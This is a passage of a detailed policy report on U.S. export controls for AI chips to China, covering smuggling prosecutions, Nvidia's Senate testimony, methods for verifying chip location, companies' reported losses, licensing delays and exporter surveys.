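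In the biggest of these cases, prosecutors in March 2026 charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the large American server maker Super Micro, and two other men with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China. One of the two, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The four counts include conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States (AsiaOne, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

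Prosecutors did not name Super Micro itself in the indictment. The Washington think tank FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) nevertheless treats the case as evidence against relying on companies to police themselves. If the allegations are true, the case would support that argument, because a compliance department is badly placed to investigate one of the company's founders. But it would also show that the government's own checks are difficult, since the defendants allegedly deceived inspectors with dummy equipment.

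### Huang's testimony

Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia had recently reinstated as chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he now believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's chips into China. He had long denied this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang maintained Nvidia itself had complied with export controls.

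Much of the questioning was about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based provider of computing power to Chinese companies. Huang said he learned in 2024 that the U.S. government was investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed didn't want it to look into some of the chips in its data centres. Nvidia put the company on a "no-sell" list in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

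Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a customer that it thought was sending them on to China or would. This claim is narrower than the legal test, because "knowledge" under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability of diversion. The statement also doesn't cover chips that Nvidia's customers resold. Huang told senators that the supply chain is "very complicated" because Nvidia sells to companies that build computers, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026).

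The argument that Nvidia should have asked more questions rests largely on Megaspeed's early history. McGuire writes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, citing the New York Times, that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a new Singapore company. Megaspeed had no customers or experience running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It later bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Each of these facts could fit an ambitious start-up, but together they called for a serious inquiry. Investigators will have to establish whether Nvidia made one.

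Nvidia's "no-sell" decision apparently didn't cut Megaspeed off either. McGuire writes that Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, possibly including Aivres, Inspur's American affiliate. Nvidia's customers can supply Aivres without a licence because the sale takes place inside the United States, but Aivres would need one to send the chips to a Chinese-owned buyer abroad.

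Huang told the committee that Nvidia had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and that its board had set up a committee on national security and export controls. He also said that no company could stop smuggling alone. The cases support this claim, though Nvidia can see far more of the market than a small reseller can.

### How many chips reach China illegally

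Nobody has a reliable count of diverted chips. McGuire considers that number the most important thing the hearings could have established, and Huang didn't provide it.

Court cases give a rough idea of the scale of chip diversion. At $30,000 a chip, the $160 million in the Hsu case would be about 5,300 chips, some of which never left the country. Servers with eight AI chips have sold for very roughly $250,000 to $500,000, so the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case could mean 40,000 to 80,000 chips. The $2.5 billion is also about as much as Nvidia's licensed sales to China in its best quarter of 2026. But it is the amount the defendants allegedly conspired to divert, which may differ from the amount that arrived.

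Outside researchers have tried to estimate total smuggling, including what was never caught. In a 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to rely on press reports and other indirect evidence. In July 2025, the Financial Times estimated from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months.

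At $40,000 each, that would be 25,000 chips, or 100,000 a year, so the two estimates are at least compatible. They are not fully independent, because both depend on what sellers and journalists could find out. Neither provides much information about 2026, and neither includes the chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

### What BIS can check

BIS has a small staff for this work, with fewer than 600 employees in 2024 and about eleven export control officers posted abroad. These officers visit foreign buyers to check that goods are where they should be. An officer responsible for several countries can't visit every new data centre in Johor, let alone return to each one a year later.

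In a December 2024 report, a Senate subcommittee's staff called enforcement "inadequate at every level". According to Miller & Chevalier's *Senate Committee Releases Report Assessing Commerce's Enforcement of Export Controls*, the staff found that funding had barely grown since 2010 while the workload had risen drastically, and that BIS still used computer systems from 2006. They also criticized BIS for imposing too few large fines, a problem that the Cadence and Applied penalties have partly addressed.

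They also found that, by the end of 2024, BIS had never brought a case against a company on the theory that it was aware of a high probability of a violation, which matters for Nvidia and other large sellers. The Cadence case doesn't really test that theory, because some of Cadence's employees knew exactly who the customer was. A case against a seller that ignored strong warning signs but received no plain admission from its customer would better show how far the government will go.

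Congress has since raised BIS's budget by 23% for fiscal 2026, to about $235 million, including several million dollars for semiconductor enforcement. The administration has asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027. More officers would help, but hiring and training them takes time, and the November rule requires BIS to review licences for five more countries.

### Ten ways to verify where chips are

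The export controls depend on someone being able to tell who is using a chip and whether it has moved. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the controls don't supply the means to do this. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, look for checks that BIS, exporters or independent auditors could introduce within about a year, and rate how reliably each check would detect a violation.

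| Check | What firms would have to do | What it could miss | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Export documents | Supply contracts, shipping papers and warehouse records for a sample of chips | Forged papers, resales abroad | Low |
| On-site inspection | Open the data centre and provide serial numbers | Dummy equipment, false labels | High |
| Remote video inspection | Install secure cameras | Staged or AI-generated video | Medium |
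| Guided video tour | Have staff carry a camera where the auditor directs | Staged or AI-generated video | Medium |
| Random return request | Send particular chips to a U.S. office at short notice | Replicas, swapped serial numbers | High |
| Location by signal delay | Update the chips' software and let them answer test signals | Chips in transit, manipulated delays | High |
| Enhanced customer checks | Collect and screen details of owners, directors and sites | Hidden owners, changes after the sale | Medium |
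| Audit of customer checks | Submit reports on those checks | Customers the exporter fails to report | Medium |
| Comparison of use and business | Get customers to declare their use and compare it with public records | Front companies with a plausible business | Low |
| Audit of rented computing | Report each customer's usage from logs and bills | Customers who use several providers | Medium |

Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on their own judgement, not on trials. The "high" rating for on-site inspections looks generous after the Super Micro indictment, though they do recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works and check the identity of the people showing them round.

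Timing a signal is the cheapest of the stronger ways to check a chip's location. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, the chip proves its identity in its reply, and the server times the round trip. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it can't be more than about 400 kilometres away, so it is not in China. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because a congested network can also cause a delay.

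The paper estimates that the chips' software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia is developing such a system, but it said the software would be optional, and a smuggler has no reason to turn it on. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would make the Commerce Department require some form of location check on exported chips.

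Random return requests work even if a chip has never been connected to a network. BIS would pick serial numbers and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or commercial office. The method is much better at catching large-scale diversion. If an operator had secretly sent away 20% of its chips, ten random requests would have about an 89% chance of including at least one of them, but if only 2% were missing, the chance would be about 18%. The method needs secure storage at embassies and a register of who owns each chip, which BIS does not have.

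Enhanced customer checks require the most work from ordinary sellers. In higher-risk cases, the exporter would trace the customer's owners and directors, usually with commercial software, and then file a form with BIS. This could have helped with a company like ALX, but it would have done little at Cadence, where employees already had the information and kept it from the people doing the checks.

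The November rule on rentals has made the proposed audit of rented computing more relevant since the study came out, but the audit would need to change. Avellar and Grunewald would add up the calculations each customer performs over a period, while section 744.24 sets its limit by the combined speed of the chips available. To check compliance, an auditor would need to know how many chips Chinese-owned customers could use at any one time across all the provider's linked sites.

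## What companies report

When companies describe the effects of the chip controls to investors, in securities filings and on earnings calls, they mostly discuss lost sales. Their public comments to BIS are more about rules that are hard to apply.

### How far to trust a filing or a comment

A listed American company can be sued or fined for misleading investors about something important, so the amounts in its filings are fairly reliable. Its risk warnings are less useful. Companies list almost anything that might go wrong, because shareholders are much more likely to sue over a danger left out than over one that never materialised. In August 2026, Nvidia warned that export controls could affect its hiring, its networking equipment and the gaming cards it sells in France. It also warned that reports of diverted chips could hurt its reputation "even when unsubstantiated and untrue". Just over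 three months later, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told senators he believed smuggling was taking place.

Sales figures by country also may not show who buys the chips or where they are used. Fortune (2025) reported that in the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia's revenue from customers billed in Singapore rose 80% to $10.1 billion, while revenue billed in China fell from $3.7 billion to $2.8 billion. According to Nvidia, 99% of the controlled data-centre revenue billed in Singapore came from American customers, not from Chinese buyers who had moved their orders there. Nvidia now sorts revenue by the location of its direct customer's headquarters, so a sale to a Taiwanese server maker counts as Taiwanese even if the server goes to Texas.

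Comments to BIS are lobbying, and exaggeration in them carries little legal risk. They are still often precise, because people who have to apply a rule notice its mistakes. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), whose members account for more than 99% of the American chip industry by revenue, sent BIS 21 pages of comments on the October 2023 rule. Among other things, it asked BIS to publish four subparagraphs that seemed to be missing from a .z entry for computers.

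### Nvidia's H20 charge

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rule. The chip's TPP of 2,368 is just under the 2,400 threshold, but its memory is fast. On 9 April 2025 the U.S. government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China anyway, along with any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its speed of connection to other chips, or a combination of the two. This left Nvidia with finished chips and commitments to suppliers for a product that had essentially no market outside China. Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge, which cut its gross margin for the quarter by about ten percentage points.

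Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s earlier in the quarter and couldn't ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose a further $8 billion of revenue in the following quarter, according to Converge Digest. Adding the charge to this lost revenue, for a total of $15 billion, would overstate the loss, because the charge covers what Nvidia had spent or promised to spend on chips, and the lost revenue is what customers would have paid, partly for the same chips.

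Nvidia's first estimate of the charge, up to $5.5 billion, was also too high because the company reused some materials. It later sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, which let it reverse $180 million of the charge.

The U.S. government began licensing H20 sales in August 2025. Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that the company could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if geopolitical problems eased. Licensed sales came to only about $60 million because the Chinese government restricted purchases. The U.S. licence requirement therefore explains the April charge well, but much less of the revenue Nvidia missed after August.

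The two governments' decisions are hard to separate completely. Nvidia reported that after American lawmakers proposed mandatory features in its chips, the Chinese government publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities, and that this discouraged customers. The Semiconductor Industry Association had warned in 2024 that foreign buyers would avoid American chips if they thought Washington could monitor them. The location checks now before Congress could also discourage buyers, even if they work as intended.

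### Paying for permission to sell

In August 2025, Nvidia disclosed that U.S. officials expected the government to receive at least 15% of the revenue from licensed H20 sales, although no regulation required this. AMD faced the same demand for its MI308, a chip it had designed for China. The demand was legally doubtful because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control act forbids fees for licence applications.

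For the H200, the government instead collects the 25% import tariff when the chips enter the United States for inspection. Nvidia said it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to customers. If customs officials valued the chips at their selling price, the tariff on the $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October 2026 would be $600 million. This is a cost of making a sale, separate from lost revenue and the cost of paperwork.

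Licensed sales to China were also small for Nvidia, at about 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue it reported for the same quarter. The share had been below 1% in the previous quarter. Nvidia also took a $0.4 billion charge in the first half of its financial year for H200 stock and purchase commitments.

The number of licensed chips waiting for buyers is unclear. Earlier in November, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne. At $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion, far more than the sales Nvidia has disclosed. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of them as sold, or the number may be wrong. If the chips are there and still belong to Nvidia, the company could take another inventory charge.

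### AMD, Applied Materials, Microsoft and TSMC

AMD took a smaller charge, of about $800 million, in the second quarter of 2025 because its MI308, like the H20, needed a licence. It estimated that the controls would cost it $1.5 billion of revenue that year. In the last quarter of 2025, after the government allowed some sales, AMD sold about $390 million of MI308s to China and reversed roughly $360 million of the charge. The net charge was therefore about $440 million, which the original figure overstates by about 80%.

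In October 2025 Applied Materials, the equipment maker that later paid the $252 million penalty, told investors that the Affiliates Rule would reduce its revenue by about $600 million in the 2026 financial year, or roughly 2% of the previous year's revenue. The estimate shows how much business can depend on whether an unlisted subsidiary is treated like its listed parent. But it was a forecast, and it could not be tested because BIS suspended the rule the next month.

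Microsoft's experience in the United Arab Emirates was more favourable. In November 2025 the company said it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips there under licences from the Biden administration, and that the Trump administration had since licensed the equivalent of 60,400 more. Microsoft said it had done substantial work to meet the security conditions, but didn't say what it cost. A company of its size can manage that work, and may benefit if smaller cloud providers can't.

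TSMC, which makes chips for hundreds of customers, warned in its 2025 annual report that its place in the supply chain limits what it knows about who uses the finished products. The warning followed the discovery in 2024 that silicon TSMC had made for another customer was in a Huawei AI processor. A foundry sees a design and a customer's name, which may not reveal where the chip will end up, though TSMC has an obvious interest in saying it could not have known. BIS partly accepted that foundries face this limit when it introduced the 3A090.a presumption for them in January 2025.

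### What companies find hard to apply

Three months after BIS introduced the headquarters test, the Semiconductor Industry Association asked what "headquartered" meant. It wanted to know whether sellers could rely on a customer's website, whether they needed a certificate from each customer, and how often they had to check again. BIS still had not defined the word when it used it in the January 2026 rule.

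The association proposed looking only at the country under whose laws a company is organised. This would make compliance much easier, because a seller could usually check it in a few minutes. But the parent companies of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are all incorporated in the Cayman Islands, so on a literal reading the test would exempt some of the buyers BIS most wants to cover.

The association's complaint about technical thresholds has a similar weakness. In October 2023 BIS created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing that lets a seller ship certain weaker chips after notifying BIS and waiting for a response. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 and a performance density of 6.7 doesn't qualify, although a chip with a TPP of 4,000 and a density of 5 does. The density limit stops a designer from splitting a powerful processor into several small ones, but the association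 saw no logical reason for the difference. It made a stronger point when it noted that products with and without access to the exception could fall under the same .z entry. A seller that knew only the code still wouldn't know whether it needed a licence.

Companies also object that they get too little time to prepare. Exporters had 30 days before the October 2023 rule took effect, but when BIS issued it, the online form for the new exception did not exist and officials had not decided how they would review notifications. Exporters had three days for the November 2026 rule, and Morrison Foerster noted that some of the changes had not been widely expected. A server maker with an order for Brazil that week had to learn that it needed a licence, find out whether its customer had an American parent and, if so, work out how to file the report. BIS can fairly argue that long notice invites stockpiling,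 but that argument is weaker for reporting forms and definitions, which it can prepare before announcing a rule.

Undefined terms cause trouble even in routine transactions. The association asked whether moving an authorised server to another building for repair counted as a new use, and what "quantity" a seller should enter when a customer wants six samples before deciding on a large order. A company that interprets such terms cautiously may lose the order to a competitor that reads them less strictly.

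Several companies may handle a chip before it reaches its user. In one of the association's examples, an exporter ships to a manufacturer that builds servers and sells them to distributors, which sell to their own customers. The exporter may know only the manufacturer. Nvidia likewise says it has no physical control of its products after a sale and must rely on its customers' and partners' compliance programmes. Companies can partly address this by negotiating contract terms such as a right to see resale records, though a supplier as powerful as Nvidia can insist on terms that a small distributor can't. The November rule has added another layer, since the distributor's customer may be a data centre with tenants of its own.

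The association also complained that foreign competitors face looser rules. It argued that even governments with similar product lists had not adopted the American controls on users and uses, and that no other country treats sharing technology with a foreign employee as an export in the way the EAR do. Some member companies had obtained licences for foreign specialists with conditions so strict that the employees couldn't do their jobs. The association didn't say how many. It thanked BIS for exempting technology related to 3A090 chips, but said overlapping entries for microprocessor and computer technology reduced the benefit.

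The association filed its comments on the October 2023 rule on the last day allowed, so the most detailed objections to the November 2026 rule may not arrive until the comment period closes in January.

### Compliance costs and lost sales

Nearly all the amounts companies have disclosed are for lost sales or unsold stock. Companies rarely report separately what they spend on checking customers, classifying products and applying for licences.

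Nvidia's accounts give a rough idea of how large that spending could be. In the quarter to July 2026, its sales, general and administrative expenses came to $1.35 billion, or 1.4% of revenue. That figure should cover most of its lawyers and compliance staff, along with its salespeople and accountants, so the export-control work of the lawyers and compliance staff probably costs well under 1% of revenue. Some other costs, such as engineers' time spent designing a chip for China, are recorded elsewhere. Even so, the H20 charge alone was more than three times that $1.35 billion.

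Compliance can take a larger share of profit at a small company, even one that loses no sales to the controls. Suppose a reseller with no Chinese customers has $5 million in annual sales and keeps 5% of that, or $250,000, as profit. Hiring a compliance specialist for $150,000 a year would cost 3% of its revenue and 60% of that profit.

Some costs of complying with the rules fall outside this division. In September 2025, Chinese regulators preliminarily found that Nvidia had treated Chinese customers unfairly by offering them weaker chips, which it had done to comply with U.S. controls. The regulators said this broke the conditions under which China had approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli networking company, so Nvidia could face a penalty in China.

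A company may also become more cautious than the rules require. In November 2026 Nvidia made its trade-compliance and national security teams report directly to the board's new export-control committee. In *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), Zhang Xiaorong, the director of a Beijing technology institute, said this could lead to "self-imposed restrictions". The article appeared in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper with an interest in discouraging such caution. But the prediction is plausible, since a compliance team gets little credit for approving a risky sale and much blame if the chips disappear.

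### Are lost sales a cost or the purpose?

Supporters of strict controls don't regard lost sales to China as an argument against them. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in its *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026) that America's most advanced AI chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". On this view, Nvidia's $2.5 billion of unshipped H20s shows that the April 2025 requirement worked. Companies with billions of dollars at stake also have good reason to call the rules unworkable when their main objection is lost profit.

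Nvidia's results support part of this reply. Its total revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026, although it said in August that it was "effectively foreclosed" from competing in China's data-centre market. It also reported supply constraints, so some of the manufacturing capacity it might have used for China could serve other customers. Huang has valued the Chinese market at $50 billion a year, which assumes that both governments would let Nvidia sell freely. Nvidia's total sales there, including gaming products, were about $17 billion in the year to January 2025.

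The Semiconductor Industry Association argued more broadly that American companies need foreign revenue to pay for research. China accounted for 35% of U.S. chip sales in 2022. Nvidia is a poor example, because its research spending rose 64% in a year, to $7.1 billion in the quarter to July 2026. A company that isn't benefiting from an AI boom could have more trouble replacing Chinese revenue. The argument is therefore more persuasive for makers of chipmaking equipment, many of which have depended heavily on sales to Chinese factories.

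The companies' best response is that a lost sale can help Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers catch up. Nvidia says its absence from China has helped competitors gain more customers and developers, which can help them challenge it elsewhere. Its filing doesn't show how much of this gain the controls caused.

Sales lost outside China are harder to defend as a purpose of the rules. Both Nvidia and the association say that some foreign manufacturers now avoid American parts in case Washington restricts them later. Neither gives a figure, and the effect would be almost impossible to count even if it is real, because these manufacturers have many reasons to choose another supplier and are unlikely to list them for Nvidia. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's chair, acknowledged in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) that national security was "making major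 changes in our marketplace".

### Small firms, resellers and universities

Large companies dominate this record. A private reseller publishes no quarterly report and may not have a lawyer with weeks to spend writing comments. It also has a reason to keep quiet, because telling BIS that it can't trace its customers may attract an inspection. Trade associations speak for some smaller members, but they tend to put most effort into the problems of the members that pay the largest fees.

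The way BIS makes rules adds to the problem. American agencies normally have to analyse how a proposed regulation would affect small businesses, but BIS usually issues its chip rules without first publishing a proposal, so that requirement doesn't apply. A small server maker can comment after the rule is issued, when it is already paying to comply.

Legion LegalTech's lawsuit over the shutdown of Anthropic's models is one of the few direct accounts from a smaller firm. It concerns the loss of a service, though, and contains little about the cost of screening customers or applying for a chip licence.

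Universities face different problems from chip sellers. Research they intend to publish is generally outside the EAR, but the hardware they use isn't. An American university with a campus in Qatar needs a licence to send an H200 server there, even if its researchers will publish everything they do with it. The semiconductor association argues for access to foreign graduates on behalf of employers, but it doesn't report how waiting for a server affects a university's research.

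## What licensing records, surveys and economic studies measure

BIS takes longer to process licence applications than it did in 2023, and chip exporters report waits far longer than the official average. Researchers know much more about these delays than about what firms spend on reading the rules and checking customers, the cost that clearer guidance could most directly reduce.

### How long a licence takes

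BIS processed 37,943 licence applications in 2023, 53% more than in 2013, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025). The part of BIS that reviews them had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, so the number of applications per position rose from about 114 a year to about 174.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 license applications in 2025, a fifth fewer than in 2023, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. Processing took 62 days on average, up from 38 in fiscal 2023. BIS calls the 2025 average expeditious, noting that it is below the 90-day statutory benchmark and close to the 2024 average of 60 days, despite a 43-day government shutdown late in 2025.

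Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees BIS, uses 2023 as her baseline. In a July letter on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she accused the agency's leaders of slowing licensing "to a trickle". Her numbers are right, but 22 of the 24 extra days were already there in 2024, before the Trump administration took office. She also cited a loss of roughly 20% of staff, but that figure covers the whole Commerce Department, not just BIS.

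Her better question was how many applications BIS had received. Without that number, a fall in applications processed could mean that exporters filed fewer or that more were waiting for a decision. The average processing time doesn't show which, because it covers only applications that BIS has finished. Suppose an office gets 100 applications, decides 80 of them in 50 days each and sets the other 20 aside. Its average stays at 50 days while those 20 wait. If it finally decides them after 400 days, the average for all 100 is 120 days.

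This is one reason the available figures differ so much. They also cover different goods and destinations.

| Average or median wait | Period | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 38 days | Fiscal 2023 | All applications BIS processed |
| 60 days | 2024 | All applications BIS processed |
| 62 days | 2025 | All applications BIS processed |
| 76 days | First half of 2025 | Chip companies' licences for allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain |
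| 135 days | Survey in early 2026 | Median for 7 technology exporters that did not list China as a primary market |
| 210 days | Survey in early 2026 | Median for 20 technology exporters that did |

Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports the 76-day figure, which comes from data the Semiconductor Industry Association collected from its members. The figure is useful because concern about China can't easily explain why the wait for Canada doubled.

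### Approvals, denials and applications on hold

In February 2025, the BIS online portal where applicants check the status of their applications listed some as "Hold Without Action". Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025) found that BIS had later sent some of these to other departments for review, but industry lawyers thought it was still holding the more sensitive ones, such as those to export advanced technology to China. Nobody outside the government has a full count of the backlog.

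BIS approved 85% of applications in fiscal 2023 but did not give a comparable rate in its 2025 report. The report contrasted the more than 2,100 licences that the Biden administration granted over four years for companies on the Entity List with the 16 new ones that BIS granted from April to December 2025. At the Biden administration's average pace, nine months would have produced about 390 licences, so the drop is very large even after adjusting for the shorter period. BIS presents the drop as the end of "rubber-stamping".

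From 2018 to 2023, BIS and its partner departments reviewed 3,934 applications involving Chinese companies on the Entity List, according to the National Law Review. They approved 2,641 of them, or 67%, but by value they approved $335 billion out of $880 billion, or 38%. Larger applications were evidently approved less often, so BIS looks more lenient when approvals are measured by count than by value.

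In 2021 alone, officials decided on nearly $560 billion worth of these applications, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024). That is about what the whole world spent on chips that year. Applicants can ask for permission to ship far more than they end up selling, and a licence normally lasts several years, so the $337 billion that officials turned down or returned in 2021 does not measure lost trade.

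Licensing records for AI chips also count approvals, not shipments. Records released by a House committee in November 2026 show that the US licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", and Beijing was still blocking imports at the time. At $30,000 each, the chips would be worth about $26 billion, eleven times Nvidia's licensed sales to China in its best quarter.

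A bill before the U.S. Congress would improve these records by requiring BIS to report how many applications it had approved, denied and returned, and how many were on hold or with another department. BIS would also have to report median processing times, which a few very slow cases distort less than they would a mean.

### The government's estimate of the paperwork

Federal agencies must estimate how much time their forms take. For its January 2026 rule on chips for China, the Bureau of Industry and Security used its standard figure of 29.7 minutes per licence application. It expected 100 extra applications a year and estimated that they would take 28.3 hours in total. At 29.7 minutes each, they would take 49.5 hours, and the bureau did not explain the difference. It gave no cost in dollars. If a compliance specialist costs $100 an hour, each application would cost about $50 in staff time.

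At 29.7 minutes, an applicant would have an average of 3.3 minutes for each of the nine certifications. BIS also expected only a "minimal increase" in work from reporting the results of the independent laboratory tests, and did not estimate what the tests would cost.

The bigger omission from BIS's estimate is the work of firms that never apply for a licence. When BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule, it expected 245 fewer applications a year, which at 29.7 minutes each saves about 121 hours across the economy. But a seller has to find out who owns its customers to know whether the rule applies. A distributor that spent ten minutes on each of 5,000 customers would need 833 hours, nearly seven times as much. If it found no sale that needed a licence, none of those hours would count in BIS's estimate.

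The estimate also leaves out the cost of waiting. If a company has $10 million of finished servers in a warehouse and pays 8% a year to finance them, a 62-day wait costs it about $136,000, far more than it would save by filling in the form faster.

### What exporters say in surveys

The most careful recent survey is *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). CSIS sent it out through three industry associations between January and March 2026 and received 31 usable responses. It did not say how many companies received the survey, so the response rate is unknown. About two-thirds of respondents were in the semiconductor industry, and 94% had more than 500 employees.

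Of the companies that answered the question on timing, 56% reported reviews averaging more than 180 days and 33% reported more than 300. These percentages are consistent with 15 and 9 companies out of 27. In a group that size, one company reporting shorter reviews would have lowered either figure by a few points. CSIS acknowledges that the sample is small and that companies with bad experiences were probably more willing to take part.

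The survey is more informative about how companies cope. Of the companies surveyed, 40% had hired outside consultants or lawyers to help them get licences, and 20% were restructuring their business to avoid products under certain control codes. Several had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn the status of an application. Small companies are less able to pay for such access, but the sample includes almost none of them.

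In July 2026 the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business with China, ran its own survey, which also had 31 respondents and no stated response rate. It covered energy, healthcare and manufacturing as well as technology. Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, reports that 66% had licences pending for at least three months, and 31% for one to two years. She says the three-month waits exceed the statutory limit. Many of them may, but some may not, because BIS can pause the time limit while it waits for an applicant to answer a question.

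Zheng also concludes that the delays achieve little, because 82% of companies said foreign suppliers offered comparable products. As sellers, these companies have an interest in saying so. If the alternatives were really as good, it is hard to see why customers would wait a year or more for the American version. Some customers don't wait, since 73% of companies said they had lost sales to Chinese competitors. Together, the answers suggest that the foreign products are good enough for some buyers but not for others.

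Long review times were a difficulty for 95% of the companies, unreliable communication from licensing officers for 57%, and unclear interpretations of policy for 48%. A better-organised website could help with the unclear interpretations and perhaps a little with the unreliable communication.

In a larger survey of the council's members, nearly half of the 175 companies that responded said U.S. export controls and sanctions had affected them (Seth, *US firms pay price for Trump's China tariffs, export controls, study finds*). Being affected could mean anything from losing a contract to filling out an extra form.

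None of these surveys reports how much firms spend on compliance. CSIS comes closest, with 35% of respondents reporting legal and consulting fees because of delays, but it doesn't say how much they paid.

### What economists have measured

Economists can avoid some of the problems of surveys by looking at what happened to companies after a control took effect. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a staff study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues, compares American suppliers whose Chinese customers had come under U.S. export controls with similar companies whose customers had not.

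The affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% relative to what the market's movements would have predicted, erasing some $130 billion of market value in total. Their bank borrowing, profitability and employment also declined. They became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including customers the controls did not cover, and the researchers found no sign that the suppliers made up for this with new customers at home or in friendly countries.

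The $130 billion measures what investors expected to lose from all causes, including lost future sales, the risk of Chinese retaliation and any extra compliance work. Nobody can tell from a share price how much each contributed. The figure is also a one-time change in value, so adding it to companies' lost revenue would count some losses twice. The study mostly covers controls imposed on named customers before the AI boom made most chip companies far more valuable, so it is little help in estimating what the November 2026 rule will cost a cloud provider in Malaysia.

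The finding about customers outside the controls matters more here. A supplier may drop a lawful customer because it expects the government to restrict that customer next, and clearer guidance wouldn't change that. It may also drop one because checking costs more than the customer is worth. Clearer guidance could save some of these sales, but the study can't show how many because both motives lead to the same decision.

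Newer studies have relied more on models. In 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives funding from technology companies, estimated that a complete cutoff from China would cost American chipmakers about $77 billion in sales in the first year and lead them to reduce research spending by about a quarter. Such a cutoff would be much harsher than current policy. The foundation also assumed that research spending falls when sales do, which has not been true of Nvidia.

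### More enforcement, less contact with industry

In November 2026, experts from CSIS and the University of Georgia warned that the Commerce Department was concentrating on enforcement while engaging less with industry. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026) presents their proposals for keeping the resulting compliance burden manageable, and argues that firms facing higher penalties need more help to avoid mistakes but are getting less. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* had made a similar point about government training in September.

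Enforcement has increased, but by less than the rise in penalties suggests. BIS reports about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. The 2025 total includes $108 million in civil penalties, $95 million of it from Cadence. Without Cadence, civil penalties would have risen only from $10 million to $13 million. The rise in indictments, from 112 to 162, is better evidence because a single case can't dominate the count. But many of BIS's cases have nothing to do with chips. Its list of convictions for fiscal 2025 includes people who sent guns to Mexico and aircraft parts to Venezuela.

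The evidence is fairly consistent that BIS has reduced its contact with companies. BIS has six technical advisory committees, through which companies used to comment on planned rules and ask what existing ones meant. Zheng writes that BIS has reportedly cut most of its work with these committees since 2025, except the one on emerging technology. BIS also postponed its annual conference for exporters. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) describes a decline in public engagement amid heavy staff turnover. Timura and Toussaint's *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (2026) adds that departing officials took expertise with them and that BIS now prefers shorter, less technical rules. Shorter rules are quicker to read but can leave companies with more questions.

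In fiscal 2025, BIS's exporter services office answered 35,516 phone calls and emails, 15% more than the year before, or about 140 every working day. That is a lot of help for a small agency, but the increase could also mean that companies were more confused. BIS doesn't report what they asked about.

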